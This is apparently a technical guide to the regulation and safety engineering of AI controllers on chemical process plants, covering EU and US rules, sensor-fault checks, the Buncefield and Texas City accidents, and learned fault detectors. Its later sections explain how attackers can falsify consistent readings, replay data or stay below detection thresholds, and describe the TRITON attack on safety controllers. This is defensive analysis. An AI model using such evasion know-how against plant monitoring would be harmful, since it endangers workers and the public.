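The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. The regulation requires independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's summary. A learned detector sold to stop a machine when its agitator fails could fall into this category. A controller that only optimises the feed probably would not, because the category covers components that ensure safety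 functions.

The regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning on the plant clearly fits the term, but it is unclear whether one whose weights were frozen after training does. Cristal Standards (2025) warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. A manufacturer with a frozen model should therefore get a written view from an assessment body before treating the model as exempt.

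In July 2026 the European Union amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, its general law on AI. The AI Act's main set of high-risk rules no longer covers machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include risk management, logging and human oversight.

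For about 18 months, then, the Machinery Regulation will apply without those AI-specific requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* blames lobbying by parts of the machinery industry for the gap. EUROGIP is less alarmed and notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply. An assessor can still fail an unsafe component, but has no harmonised AI standard under the Machinery Regulation to test it against. Until there is one, manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act.

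The AI Act's rules for safety components of critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They cover road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller on a gas network could therefore be covered, but a small reactor making chemicals for sale is not on that list. The reactor could still come under the act as pressure equipment if the AI is a safety component of the vessel and the vessel needs independent assessment. The rules for pressure equipment start on 2 August 2028.

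The amended AI Act also changes what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most AI controllers in process plants are there to improve performance, so whether they qualify will usually depend on whether their failure would be dangerous.

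It is arguable whether the AI controller in the example reactor meets the definition. Its failure can push the temperature over the limit in minutes and start a runaway, which suggests that it does. But the trip and relief valve are there to stop such a failure from causing an accident. The definition doesn't mention other protections, and the safer reading is to disregard them, because the definition concerns the component's own failure rather than the risk that remains after every safeguard has worked.

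A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly later. A plant that installs a controller in 2027 might therefore have no high-risk duties until it redesigns the system. Relying on this exemption would be unwise, since learned controllers rarely run for long without retraining, which could count as a significant change.

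### Management of change and nuclear regulation

In the United States, the duty most likely to affect an AI controller is the duty to manage changes under the process safety management rule, which OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, issued in 1992. The rule applies to processes with large enough quantities of hazardous chemicals. Before changing a covered process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must follow a written procedure that addresses the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts.

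Replacing a part with one that meets the same design specification doesn't trigger this procedure, but replacing a PID loop with a learned policy clearly does. Retraining the policy is a less obvious case, since the hardware and surrounding program stay the same but the new weights can produce a different feed at the same temperature. Few plants have a specification precise enough to show that the new policy is equivalent, so engineers should treat new weights as a change. They should do the same for a new language model, a rewritten prompt or a new limit in the gate.

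Nuclear regulation is at an earlier stage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sets out levels of autonomy, from AI that helps a person decide to AI that decides without human intervention. The commission expects closer scrutiny at the higher levels. The plan prepares the commission's staff to review applications but sets no criteria for accepting an AI controller.

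### Adaptive controllers and language-model agents

Adaptive controllers, which keep learning while they run, fit these texts worst. ISO/IEC objects that continued learning undermines verification because the controller gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A policy that updated its weights every minute would make 1,440 changes a day, too many for any management-of-change procedure to review one at a time. The AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems that continue to learn by not counting changes as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment. It doesn't explain how to specify such changes for a chemical reactor.

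Freezing the weights avoids the problem but stops the controller from adapting to changes in the process. For example, when fouling cuts the reactor's cooling by 10%, the feed has to fall from 14 to 12.6 kg/min to keep the temperature at 90 °C. An adaptive controller could find that feed rate by itself, but a frozen one might leave the reactor above its operating limit.

One compromise is to let the controller keep learning but fix the limits on what it may do. The reactor's AI controller may set the feed between 12 and 14.5 kg/min without approval, which includes 12.6. Engineers could review that range and its operating conditions once, assuming that the policy might choose any value in the range at any time. If every choice is acceptable under those conditions, a change in the weights can't make the reactor unsafe. If fouling reduced cooling by 10%, however, the reactor would settle at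 100.6 °C with a feed of 14.5 kg/min, so the range has to shrink as cooling gets worse.

The texts warn against or restrict the use of language-model agents but give no method for approving them. CISA advises against using such agents for safety decisions, and the draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 has no route for class III software. The amended AI Act creates a code for "emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI, but the code only helps determine which bodies may assess such systems and gives those bodies no criteria for the assessment.

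The supplier of a hosted model can change it without anyone at the plant touching the controller. CISA recommends asking suppliers whether the system can run on the premises, and having them disclose any sign that it could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A plant should also require a fixed model version and advance notice of updates, so that each update can go through management of change. If the supplier won't agree to these terms, the agent should only recommend changes and have no permission to write set-points.

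## Checking that sensor readings are correct

The gate that enforces the AI controller's operating conditions relies on instruments, as do the controller and the trip. If a thermometer reads 6 °C low, the gate can fail to enforce those conditions even when its logic is correct.

*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues, 2026) simulates four common sensor faults on offshore wind turbines. A stuck sensor repeats its last value. An offset adds a fixed error, a drift adds an error that grows with time, and a gain fault multiplies the true value by the wrong factor. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) also covers noise and missing data. Falsified or outdated readings need other checks.

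An AI controller can make a sensor fault harder to see. If a temperature sensor gives a falsely low reading, the controller may raise the feed until the reading returns to 90 °C. The faulty reading then looks normal, while the feed, which its meter measures correctly, looks too high. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* leaves out such closed-loop effects, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a model will perform once a controller has reacted to a faulty reading.

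### Checks on a single sensor

The cheapest checks need only one instrument. The limits below suit the reactor's thermometer.

| Check | Passes if | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Reading is between 0 and 150 °C | Broken wire, failed electronics | Any wrong value inside the range |
| Rate of change | Reading moves by less than 5 °C in a minute | Sudden jumps | Slow drift, or an offset present from the start |
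| Frozen value | Reading changes at least once in 30 seconds | Stuck transmitter, stalled data link | Stuck probe with electrical noise on top |
| Status flag | Instrument reports "good" | Faults that its own electronics can detect | Wrong calibration, fouled probe, blocked pipe |

The 5 °C limit comes from the reactor's equation. With a feed of 20 kg/min and no cooling, the temperature rises by 4 °C a minute. At 95 °C with no feed, it falls by 3 °C a minute. A faster change is probably an instrument fault, but it could be a runaway, and software that discarded the reading as implausible would hide the worst emergency the reactor can have. A fast rise should therefore stop the feed, whatever the cause. The software also has to record the jump, because a reading that drops by 6 °C and stays there will pass the same check a minute later.

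The frozen-value check works because real readings jitter. Suppose the thermometer reports once a second to the nearest 0.1 °C, and two successive readings agree by chance half the time. A run of 20 matches happens by chance about every 24 days, and a run of 30 about every 68 years. Waiting 30 seconds instead of 20 removes almost all of these false alarms. Filters and data compression can make healthy readings repeat, so the check should use raw values.

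A thermometer that drifts by 0.01 °C an hour is 6 °C out after 25 days and passes all four checks throughout.

### Duplicate sensors and voting

A second thermometer would reveal that drift. If each thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, and a gap of more than 2.1 °C (three standard deviations) suggests a fault. On the reactor, the trip's thermometer can serve as the second one. The comparison misses errors that both instruments share, such as a bad calibration. It also can't show which thermometer is wrong, so until someone finds out, the gate should compare the higher reading with the upper limit.

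With three thermometers, the trip can use two-out-of-three voting, which shuts off the feed when at least two read above 110 °C. A single faulty thermometer then can't prevent a trip by sticking low or cause a false one by sticking high.

A controller with three redundant sensors can use the median, which is the middle reading. Suppose three thermometers in a reactor read 90.2, 89.7 and 84.0 °C, and the third is faulty. The median is 89.7 °C and the average is 88.0 °C, so a controller that held the average at 90 °C would run the reactor about 2 °C too hot. When only one thermometer is wrong, the median lies between the two good readings or equals one of them, however large the error.

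Voting reduces the probability of failure on demand a great deal, provided the sensors fail independently. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test, and τ the time between tests. The approximate formulas are

one sensor: λτ/2

two out of three: (λτ)²

If a sensor fails at rate λ and is tested every τ hours, a failure goes unnoticed for τ/2 on average, so a single sensor fails on a fraction λτ/2 of demands. Voting among three sensors fails when two are down at once. At time t after a test, each of the three pairs has failed with probability (λt)², and averaging the total over the interval gives (λτ)². With 10⁻⁶ failures an hour and a yearly test, λτ is 0.00876. A single sensor then fails on 4.4×10⁻³ of demands and three voted sensors fail on 7.7×10⁻⁵, or 57 times less often.

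Common-cause failures remove most of that gain. If a share β of failures disables all three sensors together, the formula becomes

(1 − β)²(λτ)² + βλτ/2

If 5% of failures are shared between sensors (β = 5%), independent failures contribute 6.9×10⁻⁵ and shared ones 2.2×10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.9×10⁻⁴. The voted sensors are then only 15 times less likely to fail than one sensor, and shared failures make up three quarters of the total. A fourth thermometer of the same type would hardly help. A different type of thermometer, or a separate calibration, would reduce β. Testing twice a year would cut the total to about 1.3×10⁻⁴.

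The reactor's trip may fail at most 6.7 times in 1,000 demands. A single thermometer would use two thirds of that allowance, leaving 2.3 failures in 1,000 for the trip's logic and valve. Three voted thermometers would use about 4%.

Continuous comparison also finds failures before the yearly test. If it found 90% of the failures that would otherwise stay hidden until then, λ would fall to 10⁻⁷ an hour and the figure for one sensor to about 4.4×10⁻⁴. This improvement requires that someone repair the failed sensor promptly or that the plant stop relying on it.

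### Balances and data reconciliation

Instruments that measure different things can also check each other if a physical law connects those things. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) describes data reconciliation as using process equations or balances to correct inconsistent measurements.

The example reactor's feed comes from a tank on a scale. A flow meter in the pipe reads 14.0 ± 0.2 kg/min, where the ± gives one standard deviation. The scale shows the tank losing 136 kg in ten minutes, or 13.6 ± 0.3 kg/min. Everything that leaves the tank passes through the meter, so the two figures should agree.

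The residual is 0.4 kg/min. Its standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 kg/min, so the measurements are 1.1 standard deviations apart, which ordinary error easily explains. The software accepts both and combines them, giving more weight to the more precise one:

F = (14.0/0.2² + 13.6/0.3²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.3²) = 13.88 kg/min

The combined figure has a standard deviation of 0.17 kg/min, better than either instrument alone.

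Suppose the tank's weight loss gives 12.8 kg/min. The residual is then 1.2 kg/min, or 3.3 standard deviations. Random error would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,100 checks, so the software rejects the reading. Combining the two measurements would give 13.63 kg/min, which is wrong whichever instrument is right.

The rejection doesn't show which instrument is at fault. The meter could be reading high, or the scale could be missing part of the loss. Both could be correct if a leaking valve was refilling the tank while it emptied. All three explanations give the same residual, so choosing between them requires another measurement.

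The reactor's heat balance can provide another estimate of the feed rate. At a steady temperature of T °C, the feed rate is (T − 20)/5 kg/min, so a reading of 90 °C implies 14.0 kg/min, which supports the meter. But if the engineers know the strength of the cooling only to within 10%, this estimate is uncertain by 1.4 kg/min, which is more than the difference between the meter and the scale. Knowing it to within 2% would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.3 kg/min. The estimate also depends on the thermometer being accurate. If it read 6 °C low, it would show 84 °C, which implies 12.8 kg/min and would support the scale instead.

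The same balance can reveal the faulty thermometer. When the AI controller raises the feed to 15.2 kg/min to hold the display at 90 °C, the feed calculated from the displayed temperature is only 14.0 kg/min. With cooling known to within 2%, that gap is again about 3.3 standard deviations. An increase of about 9% in the cooling would produce the same gap, so the engineers have to check the cooling water before they conclude that the thermometer is faulty.

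A balance also misses fairly large errors. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the check on the feed raises an alarm only when the gap reaches 1.1 kg/min. An error that large moves the reactor's steady temperature by 5.4 °C, which is more than the margin between 90 °C and the operating limit. A threshold of two standard deviations would catch a gap of 0.7 kg/min but raise a false alarm in about one check in 22. Averaging over a longer period reduces random error, but it delays the alarm and does not reduce the error from a wrong calibration.

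### Buncefield and Texas City

In 2005, level instruments misled the operators in two major accidents, and a simple balance would have exposed both errors.

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol when its level display stopped changing at 03:05 on 11 December. Petrol kept flowing in, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by HSE and the Environment Agency. The gauge's three alarms all used the stuck reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only meant to prevent tampering. Petrol began to overflow by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

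A frozen-value check might not have been enough, because the level in an idle tank doesn't change either. Comparing the level with the inflow distinguishes a stuck gauge from an idle tank. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the flow as 550 m³ an hour, so about 92 m³ entered the tank in the first ten minutes with no change on the display. An alarm at that point would have left more than two hours to stop the flow. Later versions of the gauging system could raise such an alarm. But the site's supervisors had no access to the flow rate in that pipeline, which other people controlled from elsewhere, so the check would also have needed those people's data.

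Buncefield also shows that real instruments can depart far from the assumptions behind the failure formulas. The gauge stuck 14 times in about 102 days, or roughly once a week, whereas a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures an hour means one failure in 114 years. The formulas also assume that a test leaves the device working, but technicians at Buncefield could disable the switch by testing it.

At BP's Texas City refinery, operators overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower during a startup on 23 March. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US Chemical Safety Board, compares the displayed level with the level that investigators later calculated:

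| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It sensed the buoyancy of a body in the liquid, so once the liquid covered that body, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. A fully submerged transmitter would have read 100% at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. As the liquid heated, its specific gravity fell to about 0.55, and 0.55/0.705 is 78%, which is what the display showed. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

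This reading would have passed any software check on a single sensor because it was in range, it changed slowly, and the transmitter was responding as calibrated. Operators had reported before the startup that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors had put off the repair. A status flag that maintenance staff could set to "bad" would have made this information available to the software.

The duplicates had failed too. The sight glass, a window for seeing the level directly, was too dirty to read, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. An AI controller could easily make the same inference, so a silent alarm should count as evidence only if a recent test has shown that it works.

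A material balance would have exposed the error within minutes. The control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outlet valve was shut, so the outflow reading was false, but even the displayed figures meant that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour while its level appeared to fall. The liquid rose from about 13 feet before the restart at 9:51 to 67 feet at 11:16, or about five feet every eight minutes. Within ten minutes of the restart, the level had risen by more than the transmitter's entire span.

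The operator had to open separate screens to see inflow and outflow, and neither screen calculated a balance. The CSB notes that the HSE had already recommended material-balance summaries after the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven plant.

### Model-based observers

Simple balances work best over several minutes or when the plant is steady. A model-based observer can check readings while the plant is changing. It is a simulation that runs alongside the plant with the same inputs and adjusts its estimate towards each new measurement. For the reactor, an observer's estimated temperature E follows

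dE/dt = 0.2F − 0.04(E − 20) + L(R − E)

where R is the thermometer's reading and L sets how closely the estimate follows it. The residual is R − E.

If the thermometer suddenly reads 6 °C low, the residual jumps to −6 °C, then shrinks as the observer follows the bad reading. It settles at −6 × 0.04/(0.04 + L), where L is the observer gain. With L at 0.2 per minute, it settles at −1 °C, which normal noise could hide. With L at 0.01, it settles at −4.8 °C, but the estimate then depends heavily on the model. If fouling cut the cooling by 10% at a feed of 14 kg/min, the residual would be 6.2 °C even with a perfect thermometer. An observer is therefore good at detecting jumps and readings that stay constant when the plant should be changing. It can miss slow drift, and a change in the plant can look like a sensor fault.

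A Kalman filter is an observer that sets L from the expected errors in the model and the instruments. *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025) gives a standard test of its residuals, which squares them and divides them by their expected variance. If the filter is consistent with the plant, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. For one measurement, the result is the square of the residual's size in standard deviations. The rejected feed reading would score 11.1, above the limit of 9 that corresponds to three standard deviations.

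Martín Gómez and colleagues tested observers on a public wind-farm simulation and set their thresholds to limit false alarms. In the one scenario they report in detail, the false-alarm rate was about 0.08%. The observer detected six of nine faults within 6.3 seconds, including a stuck pitch sensor after 0.7 seconds. All three faults it missed were sensor gain faults of 5% or 10%. Missing such a fault would matter on the reactor, where a 5% gain fault would make the sensor read 85.5 °C when the temperature was 90 °C. Martín Gómez and colleagues say that the missed detections limit the method's use as a standalone safety-critical detector.

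### Learned fault detection

A learned detector models normal operation from data instead of equations. Many such detectors predict or reconstruct each reading and raise an alarm when the error is too large. Researchers often test them on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public 1993 simulation of a chemical plant with 20 commonly used faults. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the detection rate as the percentage of faulty samples that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate as the percentage of normal samples that it flags.

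Recent results are hard to use because they often give a detection rate without a false-alarm rate. In *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability*, Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich (2026) detected about 94% of 380 Tennessee Eastman fault cases. They had excluded another 32 cases in which the relevant sensors never responded persistently, and they did not measure false alarms on that benchmark.

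In tests on HAI-CPPS, a public simulation of a modular process plant, their best version identified the right pump in 29 of 30 faulty recordings but also raised an alarm in two of six healthy ones. With only six healthy recordings, the true share that trigger false alarms could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

More complex models don't always detect faults better. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of five detectors on 17 Tennessee Eastman faults. A set of linear regressions, each predicting one variable from all the others, did best overall, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 99.7%. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them, did worse on 16 of the 17 faults than a plain alarm set at three standard deviations. The paper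 doesn't give false-alarm rates.

Comparing scores across papers can mislead. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports a score of 0.896 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports an average of about 0.77 on a different measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That average covers all 20 faults, including three that most studies leave out as undetectable, so the lower number doesn't prove that the detector is worse.

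These tests also mainly cover process faults, such as a change in the feed's composition, rather than sensor faults. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tests a method on drift and step faults in the sensors of simulated jet engines. When a faulty sample raised an alarm, the method identified the right sensor 89.4% of the time. It detected small faults less often.

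Telling a faulty sensor from a faulty machine is harder. In a simulated factory, Niggemann and colleagues found the right conveyor in 12 of 15 cases in which its speed reading was wrong. They identified both the conveyor and the exact fault in only four, because a miscalibrated speed sensor has the same symptoms as a motor fault. *OperAItor* (2026), which monitors a simulated chemical process for a language-model agent, confirmed a pressure-sensor bias within a minute. But across 20 other scenarios, it ranked a true fault first in only 14, and it sometimes confused pressure-sensor bias with a restricted vent. An agent that mistook a restricted vent for sensor bias could ignore a real rise in pressure.

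Results from simulators may not carry over to real plants. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors against deliberate disturbances on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%. On the simulator, classical methods detected every instance of six of the seven disturbances. Detection rates were lower at the real facility, and the size of the drop varied by detector. The ranking of the detectors carried over better than their detection rates. Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate may be too high, since a detector that checks once a second would raise about 86 false alarms a day unless it required several positive checks in a row before raising an alarm.

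A learned detector is useful as an extra alarm, but operators have to measure its detection and false-alarm rates on their own plant's data before relying on it.

### Whether a virtual sensor is independent evidence

A virtual sensor, or soft sensor, estimates a quantity from other measurements. It can provide an independent third vote on the reactor's temperature, possibly at a lower cost than another thermometer, but only if it doesn't share a source of error with the instruments it checks.

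Suppose a model estimates the reactor's temperature mainly from thermometer A, and the trip votes between A, thermometer B and the model. If A sticks at 85 °C, the model's estimate stays near 85 °C too, and the two outvote B. The vote then fails whenever A fails, on 4.4×10⁻³ of demands, so it is no better than a single sensor. The calculation for three independent sensors would have given a failure probability of 7.7×10⁻⁵.

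The link between two measurements is often not obvious. Zong and colleagues warn that two variables can be correlated because they come from the same instrument, because a formula derives one from the other, or because a controller moves both. In their method, a language model reads the plant's documents before deployment to help select which measurements can be used to check which others. Ordinary numerical code then runs the checks and moves suspect readings towards an estimated value. This cut prediction errors by 30.7% on average in tests with real data and by 80.3% when the researchers deliberately corrupted the inputs.

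For a gate, changing a reading is riskier than flagging it. Correcting a true reading of 100 °C towards an expected 90 °C would hide an emergency. The method avoids correcting readings when many variables change together, but a real problem may show up in one instrument first.

A model that learned a reactor's temperature from a thermometer reading 6 °C low will reproduce that error, even if its live inputs are separate from the thermometer. Without reference values, a shifted or rescaled estimate can also fit normal data as well as the correct one, as Niggemann and colleagues point out. A temporary, separately calibrated thermometer during training would solve both problems. The estimate can still become wrong later. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists sensor drift, new feedstock, maintenance and changes in control policy as causes, and says that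 sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days.

The best virtual sensor for the reactor would calculate the temperature from the feed and cooling-water measurements, without using either thermometer. It could block a command to raise the feed when its estimate disagreed with the thermometers, since wrongly blocking one does little harm here. It should not replace a failed thermometer in the vote, because a change in the cooling could make its estimate wrong just when the trip depended on it.

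## Detecting falsified data and instructions

An accidental sensor fault usually makes readings disagree, so balances and duplicate sensors can find it. An attacker who knows how the readings should agree can choose false values that fit together. Suppose the example reactor is at 99 °C with a feed of 15.8 kg/min, and an attacker has changed the readings to 90 °C and 14.0 kg/min. Both pairs satisfy the heat balance, T = 20 + 5F, so its residual is zero. The deception would still show on the trip's thermometer, which would read 99 °C, and on the tank scale, which would show a loss of 15.8 kg/min, five standard deviations above the flow meter's reading. If the attacker could change those readings too, every check would pass.

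Replayed data, which are genuine earlier readings shown in place of current ones, are even harder to recognise. A recording from an uneventful day satisfies the balances because its readings were accurate when taken, and it passes the frozen-value check because they fluctuate naturally.

False data can also reach only part of the plant. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) tests "split-view" scenarios, in which the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records show the attack. A gate that took its readings from the supervisory database would miss such an attack, so gates should take readings as close to the instruments as possible.

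### The blind zone of a fixed threshold

A residual test raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold, so a patient attacker can stay below it. With a gain of 0.2 per minute, the reactor's observer produces a residual only one sixth as large as a slowly growing false offset. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the alarm is set at three standard deviations (1.5 °C), the offset can reach 9 °C without an alarm. A controller holding the displayed temperature at 90 °C would then bring the reactor to 99 °C.

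Lowering the threshold to 1 °C shrinks the hidden offset to 6 °C but causes about 65 false alarms a day at one check a minute. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) also finds this trade-off in its simulations. Counting alarms doesn't solve the problem either, because it would miss an attacker who keeps the alarm rate at its usual level, a case *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) considers.

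A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test detects slow changes better. At each check it adds the size of the residual, minus an allowance for noise, to a running total that can't go below zero. With an allowance of 0.7 °C and an alarm limit of 5 °C, a residual held at 1.2 °C raises an alarm after about ten checks. A residual held at 0.7 °C never does, so an offset of 4.2 °C can still go undetected. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) notes as a further advantage that an attacker would need the full history of readings to know the current total.

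The gate's feed limit of 14.5 kg/min also helps, because reaching 99 °C takes 15.8 kg/min. The limit helps only if the feed meter is accurate and the cooling is normal.

### Authentication, one-way links and separate sensors

Authentication lets the gate check where a reading came from and whether anyone has changed it. The transmitter uses a secret key to compute a short code from the value, the time and a running count, and sends the code with the reading. The gate repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If someone has altered the value or the time, the codes won't match. A replayed message still has a valid code, so the gate must also reject messages with an old time or a count it has already seen.

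Authentication requires the plant to manage keys, keep clocks synchronised and buy instruments that can compute the codes. An expired key or a clock error can make the gate reject good readings. Many existing thermometers send an analogue current, which can't carry a code, so authentication starts at the input card and leaves the wiring unprotected. Authentication also doesn't make a reading correct. If the true temperature is 90 °C, a thermometer that reads 6 °C low will send 84 °C with a valid code.

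A one-way gateway, such as the link from the trip's thermometer to the AI controller, lets data leave a network but not enter it. Engineers therefore can't use the link for remote repairs, and the receiving computer can't request a lost message again. False readings still pass through the gateway, and it doesn't stop someone from connecting an infected laptop on the protected side.

The strongest of these defences is probably a sensor that the attacker can't reach. For the reactor, that could be a second thermometer wired directly to the gate, with no connection to the plant network. The plant would have to buy, wire and regularly calibrate this thermometer, and someone standing beside the reactor could still tamper with it.

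### Known test signals

A gate can also test whether readings are live by adding small secret changes to the commands and looking for their effects. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) calls this dynamic watermarking. It explains that replayed readings contain no response to the current changes, so the residual becomes correlated with those changes and exposes the replay.

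Suppose the gate raises or lowers the reactor's feed at random by 0.5 kg/min each minute. Each change should move the temperature by about 0.1 °C in the next minute. The gate includes the change in its prediction, then multiplies the residual by the change. With live readings, these products average zero. With replayed readings, the predicted effect is missing and the average is

−0.2 × 0.5² = −0.05

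If noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, each product has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The average must cover 225 minutes, nearly four hours, before −0.05 is three standard deviations from zero.

A change of 2 kg/min would cut this to 14 minutes, but the temperature would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 °C, and the feed would sometimes reach 16 kg/min, above the gate's limit. Holding a single 0.5 kg/min change for longer is a better compromise because it moves the temperature by 1.5 °C in about 23 minutes and keeps the feed within the limit. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), which extends the method to nonlinear plants, also weighs detection against the loss of control performance.

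Even 23 minutes is too slow to protect a single command, because a feed of 20 kg/min takes the reactor over its operating limit in 4.6 minutes. Test signals are more useful for finding a replay that has been running for some time. They don't detect a constant offset added to live readings, because the temperature still responds to each change. They also fail if the attacker learns the pattern and can imitate the response.

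### Physical invariants on a water-treatment testbed

Physical invariants are relations that must hold while the plant works normally, such as the balance between a tank's level and its flows. Researchers often test them on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small six-stage treatment plant in Singapore. Its public recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

Writing invariants by hand takes a lot of expert work. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues report in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that experts from Singapore's water agency spent months trying to model SWaT and failed. The paper's detector, GeCo, presented in 2025, learns the equations from normal data. For one tank, it learned that the next level equals the current level plus 0.192 times the inflow, minus 0.197 times the outflow, plus a small constant. GeCo then applies a CUSUM test to each variable separately,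 so an alarm also shows which reading looks wrong.

| Method | Attacks detected, out of 36 | False alarms in the attack recording |
|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 31 | 4 |
| Rules written by experts | 19 | 3 |
| Logical rules learned from data | 31 | 182 |
| Four simple heuristics | 27 | 18 |

GeCo's alarms covered 79% of the time under attack, so the result doesn't depend on a few chance alarms. But Wolsing and colleagues chose its alarm settings separately for each testbed, which may have improved the result. With default settings on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process, GeCo detected all five attacks in 6.7 hours of data with no false alarms.

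Many published scores are less reliable because some researchers use point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. A one-second alarm during a ten-hour attack then counts as ten hours of correct detection. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes the practice as common but avoids it.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated five detectors without point adjustment, using the same scoring rule for all five and setting each threshold so that 1% of normal training data would exceed it. On SWaT's later recording, four detectors raised false alarms during 78% to 80% of normal operation. GeCo did so during only 1.3%, close to the 1% target.

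GeCo did much worse on WADI, a water-distribution testbed. Wolsing and colleagues had reported that it detected 11 of the 14 attacks there with no false alarms. Under Shi and colleagues' scoring, it scored 0.675 at separating attacked moments from normal ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one counts attacks and the other scores every moment with a different alarm rule. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on a single score.

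The disagreement over TranAD, a neural-network detector, is larger. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) report that 88.5% of the moments it flagged on SWaT were real attacks. Shi and colleagues gave it a score of 0.428, worse than guessing. Kreso and colleagues plausibly suggest that such detectors miss subtle attacks because a network trained to reproduce normal data may reproduce a small falsification just as accurately.

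Retraining a detector on recent data to keep up with changes in the plant can cause the detector to classify an attack as normal. One SWaT attack lasts about ten hours. When Shi and colleagues kept updating the definition of normal from a 12-hour window, GeCo's score on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518. A plant should therefore retrain a detector only on data that someone has reviewed.

Some plants also have few usable invariants. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that linear mass balances don't apply to the thermal loops in one testbed, and it excludes SWaT's chemical analysers because their baselines had drifted by 18 standard deviations.

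At GeCo's rate of four false alarms in four days, stopping the example reactor's feed at every alarm would halt it needlessly about once a day, which is too often. A better response is to hand control to the fallback controller and call an operator. Since GeCo also missed five attacks, the absence of an alarm shouldn't count as evidence that the readings are genuine.

### The 2017 attack on a plant's safety controllers

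Attackers can also target the trip. In 2017 a group reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East through the plant's business and control networks. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the group's malware changed the safety controllers' firmware (their built-in software) in memory. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) says the malware let attackers read and change memory and run their own code on the controllers.

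Bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. The investigation that followed found the intruders. Without those bugs, the controllers might have continued to appear healthy after losing the ability to stop the process.

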